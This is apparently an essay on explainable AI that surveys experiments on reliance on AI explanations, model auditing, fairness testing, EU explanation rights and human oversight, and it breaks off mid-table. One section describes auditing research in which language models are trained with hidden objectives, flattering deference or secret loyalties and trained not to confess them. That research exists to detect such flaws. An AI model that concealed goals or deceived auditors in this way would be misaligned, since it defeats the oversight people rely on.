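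On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. With the system's advice and confidence scores, they reached 89 per cent, better than either people or the system alone. When LIME's highlighted words were added, they reached 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve results on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the recommended answer made people less accurate when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also added an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the system was unsure. People then followed uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

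Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before they accepted an AI system's advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system recognised the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The paper calls such obstacles cognitive forcing functions.

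The table shows how well the 199 participants did at picking the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced their reliance on wrong advice by 16 points, or roughly a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individual results vary). They still did far worse on the questions where the AI system's advice was wrong than people who had no AI system. Those who said they trusted the system more also followed more of its wrong advice. The experiment had no group that saw advice without explanations, so it does not show how much of the overreliance the explanations caused.

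Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the system explained its output made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less emphasis on explanations.

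Whether the person or the AI system was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the system was better, adding a person made the results worse than the system's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell better when to trust the system. An experienced loan officer might therefore benefit from advice that a trainee would do better to follow without question.

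### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any answer, which might make its explanations more useful than a list of attributions, or only more convincing. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. Their October 2026 results cover 420 papers and resemble the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

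However, people gained more from the AI in experiments where it explained its output than in experiments where it did not. This is weak evidence that the explanations caused the larger gain, because the experiments may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. They also measured the gain against people working alone, and by that measure people will gain if they simply follow a strong system more often.

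Trials that randomly assign people to see explanations give better evidence. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which were right about 70 per cent of the time. Some also saw explanations in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People with neutral explanations followed the predictions more often than people with none. Much of the extra reliance in the explanation groups was on wrong predictions, which is probably why their accuracy did not rise.

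Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used a newer model, GPT-5.1. They showed 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars the photographs, technical details and asking prices of 16 cars. The participants decided whether each price was reasonable, with advice that was right for 75 per cent of the cars. Half of them also saw the model's reasons:

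| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points. The formula from the lending example, adapted to advice that is right 75 per cent of the time, gives the same answer (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 3). People followed the model more often and were no better at spotting its errors, though the small fall in the second row could easily be due to chance. Even the group that saw the most information was right only 66.9 per cent of the time, so it would have done better by always following the advice. Across the whole experiment, about two thirds of the advice that people rejected was right.

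Some participants also saw two partial assessments, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right equally often whether or not the partial assessments agreed. People still treated agreement as a sign that the advice was right and followed the advice more. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions. Overall, the partial assessments reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. With many real systems, agreement probably is some evidence that the advice is right, so relying on it would be less of a mistake than it was here.

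The most favourable of these trials was *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning had an accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. Their accuracy was also 7.2 points higher than that of radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, although the statistical uncertainty in this second difference ranges from almost no advantage to 14 points.

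Some of that advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it did not. Spitzer and colleagues still found a benefit after adjusting for this difference. They found no significant benefit when they compared only cases where every kind of output was right or every kind was wrong, but this comparison leaves out many of the cases where AI advice mattered most. They think the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. Their figures give little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30 per cent of the time with the reasoning and 25 to 31 per cent without it.

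### Persuasion, overload and delay

An explanation can make a wrong answer convincing because every part of the explanation is true. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI system wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so a reader who looks only at them will accept the wrong classification.

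The same can happen with a credit refusal, as Martens and colleagues show with an invented case. A bank tells a woman that it would have approved her with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan. It does not tell her that it would also have approved her if she had been a man. The explanation may be accurate, but it leads her to try to improve her finances rather than challenge the bank's discrimination.

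People may also overlook errors in reasoning when they agree with the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with a language model and had more trust in it noticed fewer flaws in its written reasoning. This is a correlation, so trust may have made people careless, or missing the flaws may have left them with no reason to distrust the model.

A bank also cannot rely on its staff to pick the most useful kind of explanation. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted errors in some of it. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they more often saw errors where there were none, and they reported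 high trust but little willingness to check.

Too much information can also hide what matters, as it did for the people who saw all eight weights of a model for apartment prices. Martens and colleagues imagine a refused applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important inputs, when an extra $200 of income would have changed the decision. But length alone does not determine how people respond to an explanation. In the radiology trial, one group saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. These lists were only slightly longer than the step-by-step reasoning, yet when the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists chose it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in each format.

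Explanations also take time to read. In the trial by Marusich and colleagues, people given extremely persuasive explanations took much longer to decide and were no more accurate. Timing began only after the whole text had appeared on the screen, so the full delay was even longer. A bank can accept a delay that prevents mistakes, as the 30-second wait in the meal experiment was meant to do, but a delay caused by florid prose doesn't have that benefit.

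### When an explanation makes advice easier to check

Fok and Weld think explanations improve decisions mainly when they let people check the advice. In their example, an AI system says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, which the user could verify only by solving the maze herself. If the system also draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it runs through a wall. An explanation that misdescribed how the system found the path would be just as useful to her if the path was correct, so for a single decision Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than whether she can check the answer.

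They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed such checking, and whether people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone:

| | Number of results | People with AI outperformed both |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed checking | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation did not allow checking | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people did equally well when given only the advice and the system's confidence, so the explanations may not have helped. Most of the 24 explanations were attributions, which show what influenced the system's answer but not whether the answer is right.

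Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the maze example with 340 people. The AI system picked one of four exits and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half of the participants also saw its path highlighted. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not measurably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted wrong exits less often. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. Checking a small maze takes little effort anyway, so the path saves almost none. In a large maze, tracing the path is far less work than searching for one, so more people check. This fits the finding from the DARPA programme that explanations helped only when the task was difficult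 enough.

The mazes were an ideal case because the system's path visibly ran through a wall whenever it chose the wrong exit. Explanations in real use rarely expose errors so clearly. Even in a maze, checking is better at confirming a right answer than at ruling out a wrong one, since a path through a wall shows that the explanation is wrong but not that the maze has no other way out.

Loan predictions are harder to check because they concern the future. No explanation can show a loan officer whether an applicant will default, but it can help her catch errors in the data behind the prediction. If the explanation cites a missed payment in March, she can look at the account and may find that the bank recorded it by mistake.

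Most of the many experiments with disappointing results gave participants no practical way to use the explanation to check the advice, so they provide little evidence about explanations that do. This is the best reply to people who conclude from those experiments that explanations do not work. However, only five of the results in Fok and Weld's comparison involved checkable explanations, and Fok and Weld themselves decided which ones qualified. The five tasks, which included mazes and trivia questions, also had definite answers. Perhaps no explanation can make advice on lending, bail and many medical decisions easy to check, so accepting the reply means partly conceding that explanations do not work for those decisions.

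The content of an explanation also matters. Participants in the car experiment could look at the photographs and technical details, yet the model's reasons did not help them find its mistakes. To check whether a price was reasonable for a car with a certain mileage, they would have needed to know what similar cars cost. A list of those prices might have helped them more than the model's reasons did.

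*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar contrast. People who used a system's explanations more said they relied on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on the system less. Looking at evidence may make people more independent, or people who already distrust a system may be more likely to look. Some participants also noticed logical fallacies in the explanations and took them as a sign that the advice was unreliable. This suggests that readers can check arguments as well as evidence.

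### Finding faults in a model

Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and think explanations may be more useful for developing and auditing models. A developer can compare hundreds of explanations and change the inputs to test a suspicion. She may also learn from an explanation when the system's answer is correct. For example, if a lung cancer detection model bases a correct diagnosis on a mark outside the lung, she has probably found a spurious cue, a feature that accompanied the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

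Testers find such a cue much more easily if they have been told what to look for. A tester who knows that one hospital's scanner leaves a mark in the corner can check whether the heat map highlights that corner, while one who doesn't may take the highlight for noise or never look at the right images. A fair test of whether explanations reveal unknown faults therefore has to keep the fault secret from the tester.

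People can miss even systematic faults when they see explanations. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study in which 457 clinicians used AI advice. When the advice was systematically biased, they diagnosed less accurately, by 11.3 percentage points, and seeing explanations based on the images made no significant difference to this harm. However, the clinicians had patients to diagnose, and a developer who was looking for bias and had more time might have learned more from the same images.

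For language models, researchers have developed a test called an auditing game. They train a model to have a hidden flaw, such as a secret objective, and an auditor who doesn't know the flaw tries to find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Marks and colleagues as one example. To measure what an interpretability tool contributes, researchers compare auditors who have the tool with auditors who don't, because an auditor might find the flaw without it, just by asking the model enough questions.

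*AuditBench* (2026), which Arthur Conmy co-wrote, makes such comparisons possible on a larger scale. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. The models do not disclose the behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent audits them using white-box tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and black-box tools, which use only its inputs and outputs. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that had other language models write many different prompts for the model being audited.

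A lending example shows why this simpler approach can work well. Suppose someone has trained a language model to favour applicants from one town and to deny doing so. An auditor can have another model write a thousand invented applications, change only the town in each and compare the decisions. A large gap reveals the preference directly. If she instead found a feature for that town inside the network, she would still have to test whether it affected decisions. White-box tools might have an advantage when a flaw appears only in rare circumstances, because a thousand applications may not include one that triggers it.

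The results also depend on how researchers planted the flaw. In *AuditBench*, the agent found behaviours more easily when the models had learned them from artificial documents than from demonstrations. Extra training against confessing made the flaws harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* adds that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted flaws will also find natural ones. Narrow training for a single flaw may leave traces that ordinary training would not. A bank's developers could reduce this uncertainty by also testing their tools on earlier versions of their own model with faults they have since discovered, without telling the testers what those faults were.

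## Fairness, the right to contest, and responsibility

A bank's developers, its regulator and the applicants it refuses all look for faults in its lending model. The regulator wants to know whether the model discriminates, a refused applicant wants to know whether she can challenge the decision, and both may want to know who is responsible for it. Each of these questions requires different information.

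### Why a zero for gender proves little

The bank's formula doesn't use gender, so gender contributes nothing to any score. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply with the same income and payment record as the refused applicant. The bank will approve those who have been in their jobs for about two years and eight months or more, which might be 70 of the men but only 40 of the women.

Job tenure is a proxy here, an input that carries information about a protected trait. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, mention an applicant's university, hobbies and postcode as other possible proxies. They call a model unfairly biased if it treats members of a group worse than others without justification, for example by making certain errors about them more often. The zero for gender doesn't prove that the model is fair, and the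 gap in approvals doesn't prove that it is unfair in this sense, since the bank may be able to justify using job tenure. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports criticism of using explanation methods to detect bias, and draws a parallel with "fairness through unawareness", the strategy of leaving protected traits out of a model and hoping that this makes it fair.

The zero can even depend on a setting in the software. Suppose the bank adds gender to the formula with a weight of zero, half of the applicants are women, and women have been in their jobs for three years on average and men for five. The refused applicant has been in her job for two years. If the software treats the inputs as independent, SHAP gives her tenure a contribution of −0.6 and her gender 0. If it takes the correlation into account, including her gender before her tenure lowers her expected score by 0.3, because women tend to have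 shorter tenures, while including it after her tenure changes nothing. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives −0.15 for gender and −0.45 for tenure.

The model treats her identically in both cases, and neither number shows how often the bank refuses women. A contribution other than zero need not be a sign of harm. If the bank added 0.6 points to every woman's score, the attribution would clearly show that gender mattered, and the gap in average scores would disappear. (Using gender in this way might itself be illegal.)

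### What explanations add to tests of outcomes

Many researchers expect explanations to make AI systems fairer. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, for example, argues that explanation methods can help uncover bias and so ensure fair decisions. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) examined 175 articles for *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* and identified seven typical claims of this kind. They found that the claims were often vague, without a moral basis or inconsistent with what the methods can do. They ask anyone making such a claim to specify which explanation method is supposed to improve which kind of fairness, how, and for whom.

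The claim that uncovering bias ensures fairness fails on the third of these points, because someone still has to change the system. The evidence for bias can also be weaker than it looks. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that explainable AI "strongly supports" fairness, and describes a project that applied LIME to models predicting whether young offenders would reoffend. The models relied largely on static variables, which are facts a young person cannot change, and the researchers concluded that the models were learning to be biased. LIME was useful for showing what the models relied on, but past offences are static too, and a court might legitimately consider them. To find out whether the models wronged a group, the researchers also had to compare how the models treated different groups.

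The bank can make such a comparison without any explanation method, either by counting approvals, as above, or by comparing errors. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in each group would repay, and the bank approves only people who would. It then wrongly refuses 10 of the 80 reliable men and 40 of the 80 reliable women. In practice, the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so to compare errors it would need other evidence, such as a trial in which it approves some applicants just below the passing score.

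Explanations become useful once a test has found a gap, because they can help locate its source. In a weighted sum, the gap between two groups' average scores is

Σ weight × difference between the groups' averages for that input

If men and women differ only in average tenure, by two years, tenure accounts for the whole gap of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. The developer can then check whether short tenure predicts default equally well for women who took time out to raise children and for other applicants. If it doesn't, she might replace tenure with total years of work and repeat the test. With a neural network, she could compare the two groups' average attributions, but she would first have to check that the attributions were faithful.

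A regulator who depends on the bank for explanations has less evidence. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that post hoc methods cannot reliably certify a model's fairness if they have access only to its inputs and outputs. A dishonest bank could even deceive LIME with a program that recognises the often odd variants LIME creates and scores them with a harmless formula, while scoring real applicants with a discriminatory one. The survey also argues that explanations can be unfair even if the decisions are fair. For example, a surrogate model might imitate the bank's network well for men but badly for women, so women would receive less accurate explanations of their refusals.

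To compare groups, the bank has to know who belongs to them, but data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to make such comparisons easier. Companies that provide or use AI systems may now, in exceptional cases, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data would not suffice, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out that the new rule permits these checks but does not require them. A separate duty for providers of high-risk systems to look for bias does not yet apply.

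### Reasons, grounds and advice

The refused applicant cannot run a group test. She has only her own case, and she may want to know why the bank refused her, whether she can challenge the refusal, or what to do next time. The same explanation rarely answers all of these questions:

| | What she has to learn | Explanation that can provide it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the decision | What counted against her, and compared with whom | An attribution with a stated reference | Tenure lowered her score most, compared with the average applicant |
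| Grounds for a challenge | Whether the bank used false data or an unacceptable criterion | The data it used, and what would change if an entry were wrong | Without the missed payment she would have scored 2.6 |
| Advice for next time | Which changes within her power would lead to approval | A counterfactual limited to such changes | Eight more months in her job would be enough |

Suppose the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake. From the counterfactual "with no missed payment, we would have approved you", she would know exactly which entry to check. It is useless as advice, because she cannot go back and make a payment the bank believes she missed. A program that offers only changes she can make would leave out the counterfactual most useful for contesting the decision. If she saw only the advice to earn €44,000, she might never learn that the missed payment was on file.

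Even a counterfactual that is true of the model can be bad advice. If the applicant has to change employers to earn €44,000, her job tenure falls to zero and her score drops to 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.4. She would need €56,000 in the new job. The search for a counterfactual changed one number and kept the others fixed, but her actions may change several at once. The bank may also retrain its model before she reapplies, so the advice is reliable only if the bank promises to honour it.

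To challenge a decision, a person also needs a standard to judge it by. If the bank's reason is "Your tenure was too short", the applicant can dispute it only if she can argue that the bank should not have counted her tenure, or should have counted it differently. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without some insight into why they were made. This is plausible, but the applicant would not learn the approval rates for men and women from an explanation of her own case, and those rates may be her best evidence of discrimination.

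### Data protection law

In the EU, the applicant's main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to see the data a company holds about them and, for automated decisions, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

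A company can't always avoid these duties by having an employee sign every decision. The law firm Arthur Cox describes a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. A bank that buys its scores from an agency and nearly always follows them probably draws strongly on them. If a loan officer really makes up her own mind, Article 22 may not apply.

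The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. The CJEU held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must explain the procedure and principles but need not disclose the algorithm. If trade secrets are at stake, an authority or court can examine the information in private and decide what the person may see.

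The court also held that a complex formula alone would not be intelligible enough, and suggested that a company could state how far different personal data would have changed the result. A counterfactual may therefore satisfy the law. But under the ruling, an explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision, so "an income of €44,000 would have been enough" should not suffice if it leaves out a disputed payment. The applicant can also request her data under Article 15 and find the wrong entry there. Neither article obliges the bank to tell her how to succeed next time.

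### The AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. *Article 13* requires the provider, who supplies the system, to make it transparent enough for the deployer, here the bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that include the system's accuracy and known risks. The instructions must include information that helps explain an output only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly oblige a provider to build in an explanation method.

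Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a person, such as a loan officer, makes with the system's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

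The right to explanation was a late addition to the AI Act. The Commission's first proposal imposed duties on companies but gave the people affected no individual rights, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024).

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For a bank that uses a lending model, the position in December 2026 is:

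| Provision | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Give the person her data and explain the logic of automated decisions | Applies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limit solely automated decisions and allow people to contest them | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Give the bank information about the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Make effective human oversight possible | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
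| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, but present effect doubtful |

The Omnibus neither amended nor postponed Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its start. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then only if the systems' designs change significantly afterwards, with exceptions for prohibited practices and for systems that public authorities use. Every lending model in use today is already on the market, so Article 111, read literally, also exempts the banks that use these models from Article 86. A refused applicant would therefore be unwise to rely on the AI Act for now. If a loan officer made the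 decision herself, the applicant may have no right under either law to an explanation of the system's part in it.

### What an overseer needs

A right to contest a decision is worth little if the person who reviews it cannot correct it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what someone needs in order to oversee an AI system effectively. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risks, and derive four conditions from it:

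| Condition | What it means | How a loan officer might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would avert it | She sees a score of 1.8 and cannot tell what it is based on |
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | She can click "override", but the bank ignores it |
| Self-control | She can decide on any available course of action and carry it out | She is too exhausted to pay attention |
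| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other interests | She wants to finish quickly and does not care who is refused |

Oversight is effective only if all four conditions hold. Sterz and colleagues regard the first three as together enough for moral responsibility, so they summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An officer who understands the model, can override it and deliberately lets it discriminate is responsible for the result but is not an effective overseer. How much knowledge or power an overseer needs depends on the context. Someone who supervises a factory robot may need a stop button, while an officer who reviews university applications may only need the ability to disregard a recommendation and report the problem.

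Explanations contribute to epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that can help or hinder oversight and mark which conditions each one usually affects. In their list, understandability of the system, which includes explanation methods, helps only with epistemic access, whereas training the overseer can help with all four conditions. Their assessment rests on argument and earlier research, not on an experiment that compares the 16 factors, but it is hard to dispute in this case because an explanation cannot repair a disconnected override button or relieve an officer's fatigue.

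Explanations may indirectly affect the other conditions. For example, Sterz and colleagues suspect that officers who must file a report whenever they override the system may avoid overriding it if they think they cannot justify the decision. An explanation might give them something to write in the report. But the bank created that pressure and could also remove it by requiring reports when officers follow the system too.

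An explanation is not enough for epistemic access either. The officer also needs expertise in lending and time to think. If she sees a high risk score first, she may notice mainly the facts that fit it, so it can help to let her judge the case before she sees the system's output. The experiments on reliance showed that an explanation can also make people more willing to follow wrong advice, and they may then be less able to notice a risk.

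Article 14 of the AI Act addresses some of the same issues. It requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These provisions mostly concern the overseer's knowledge and power. Article 14 does not mention the overseer's intentions, which depend more on how the bank chooses, pays and manages its staff than on how the provider designs the system.

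### The argument for giving reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues go further than Sterz and colleagues and argue that a responsible person often needs to know the system's reasons for its recommendation. Their example is Herbert, a human resources manager who has to fill a management position. If he rejects April, a Black applicant, because of her race and gender, people can rightly blame him, but if a fully automated system rejects her for the same reasons, there may be nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

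Baum and colleagues give two motives for closing the gap. One is justice towards April. The other is that someone who can expect blame has an incentive to decide carefully. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. For morally problematic decisions, it is desirable that someone can properly be held responsible.
2. This often requires a human in the loop, a person who receives the system's recommendation and makes the decision herself.
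3. People are responsible for a decision only if they know enough about what they are doing.
4. To know enough, the person in the loop needs an explanation of the recommendation, and an explanation in terms of reasons is especially suitable.

The third step depends on how one describes the decision. If Herbert follows a recommendation that rests on April's race, he may be responsible for rejecting her application but not for discriminating against her, because he did not know he was doing so. If he saw the system's reasons, he could no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

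Reasons are considerations that count for or against a decision, such as "she has missed a payment". Baum and colleagues think reasons matter most when the person and the system disagree. Suppose the lending model recommends refusing an applicant whom the loan officer would approve, and the officer knows that the missed payment was the bank's mistake. If the model gives the missed payment as its reason, she can see that the recommendation rests on that mistake and override it. If she sees only the recommendation, she cannot tell whether the model has overlooked what she knows or has found something she does not know. A description of which artificial neurons were active would not help her, because she could not weigh it against her own reasons.

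One objection is that whoever built the system or decided to use it is always responsible anyway. Baum and colleagues reply that perhaps nobody could have foreseen the discrimination, in which case nobody is indirectly responsible for it either. And if only the developer is responsible, the many companies that use the system have little incentive to be careful. They also mention a rival account by Filippo Santoni de Sio and others, who try to keep AI systems under meaningful human control without requiring explainability.

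Another objection concerns the fourth step. People can be responsible for relying on something whose workings they do not know. A doctor may not know how a drug works, but if she knows from trials how often it helps and harms, she can be blamed for prescribing it recklessly. Similarly, a loan officer might know from group tests and error rates that the model is usually right and treats women fairly. She would then seem to know enough to be responsible for following it, even without knowing its reasons in a particular case.

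Distinguishing between descriptions of the same decision partly answers the objection. Knowing the model's error rates can make the officer responsible for trusting the model, but perhaps not for refusing this applicant because of a false record the officer could have corrected. The objection is therefore strongest in routine cases, where the officer has no information beyond what the model uses. The case for providing reasons is stronger when the officer has other information, or when the applicant asks her to justify the refusal.

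It is also unclear whether an AI system has reasons at all. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be appropriate to explain a system's outputs by its own reasons, starting from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well for them. But even if a system can have reasons, a program that explains an output in terms of reasons may give the wrong ones. An officer who accepted a respectable but false reason for discriminating would be no better informed than Herbert, who had no reason to go on.

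A correct explanation also creates a risk for the officer. Once the bank has shown her the model's reasons, it may blame her even for bad decisions she had no time to examine or no authority to reverse. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, she would not be responsible for these decisions, however well she understood them.

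## Choosing an explanation for a purpose

It is much harder to show that one explanation serves a purpose better than the alternatives than to argue that a counterfactual suits a refused applicant or a comparison of groups suits a regulator, which is fairly easy. The unresolved question in explainable AI is therefore which explanation does most to satisfy a given desideratum for a given person and context, and whether any explanation helps at all.

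Let Y(e, p, d, c) be the degree to which an explanation e satisfies a desideratum d for a person p in a context c. To choose an explanation, researchers would have to find the e with the highest Y. They would also have to show that this Y is higher than it would be with no explanation or with another use of the same money, such as more thorough testing of the model.

Suppose the applicant wants to be approved next time, has no training in statistics and will spend ten minutes on the bank's letter. To establish that the letter should say "eight more months in your job would be enough", researchers would have to show that this gets more people like her approved than a list of how much each factor contributed to the decision, or a letter that only says no. They have made such comparisons for very few combinations of person, purpose and context, and have instead proposed ways to reason about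 the choice.

### Means and ends

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the epistemic principle that someone who wants to know or understand something ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that end. In his account of explainable AI, the topic (what to explain), the stakeholder (to whom) and the goal (why) determine which instruments (how) are suitable. To find one, the bank would start with the applicant's goal, work out what she needs to know to reach it, and look for a method that provides this knowledge.

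Buchholz includes the topic because one person can have several questions. He imagines a loan applicant who is interested in machine learning. She may ask both why the bank refused her and how the model works inside. The two questions need different methods even though the stakeholder is the same, so people's roles alone are not enough to choose a method for each question.

The goal can also rule out a method. According to Buchholz, counterfactuals suit an applicant who wants to contest a decision, but the bank should not use them to tell her how to succeed next time. He relies on Karimi and colleagues, who point out that counterfactuals ignore how one change in a person's life causes others, as when an applicant has to change employers to earn more. His conclusion seems too strict, because a counterfactual about staying in the same job has no such side effect and could be good advice.

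Under this account, the bank should use whichever methods further its end, but the account doesn't specify which methods do. Buchholz classifies methods by the purposes their developers intended. LIME's developers, for example, intended it for a system's users, but Hase and Bansal found a clear benefit from LIME on only one of the two kinds of data they tested. Buchholz does explain why a vague purpose makes it impossible to choose a method, and he criticises the GDPR and the draft AI Act for not specifying what their transparency rules should enable people to know. The CJEU has since partly filled this gap for the GDPR by requiring explanations that let people understand and challenge a decision.

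*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) divides purposes more finely, into two long-term goals (understanding a model and trusting it), seven objectives (such as improving the model or contesting a decision), and five tasks (such as judging whether one prediction is reliable). A task can serve several objectives. For example, detecting discrimination can help a loan applicant contest a refusal, or lead a loan officer to disregard the score.

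Suresh and colleagues also describe people by their knowledge, which may come from textbooks, using tools or personal experience. They give the example of a mortgage applicant in a neighbourhood where lenders have long refused loans. The explanation "Had your income been $3000 higher, you would have received the loan" puts the burden on her to change. Evidence that the model treats her neighbourhood unfairly would be more useful if she wants to challenge the bank.

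They checked their categories by applying them to 58 papers. Improving a model and justifying decisions each came up in 21 papers, but contesting a decision came up in only seven. Their framework does not prescribe when to use a particular method. They suggest that researchers compare methods at the level of tasks, which are specific enough to measure.

### Asking people what matters

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people which qualities an explanation needs for different uses. They surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 people with experience of financial investment. Participants rated 12 criteria from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) for up to six uses. These are some of the average ratings:

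| Criterion | Improving a model (experts only) | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
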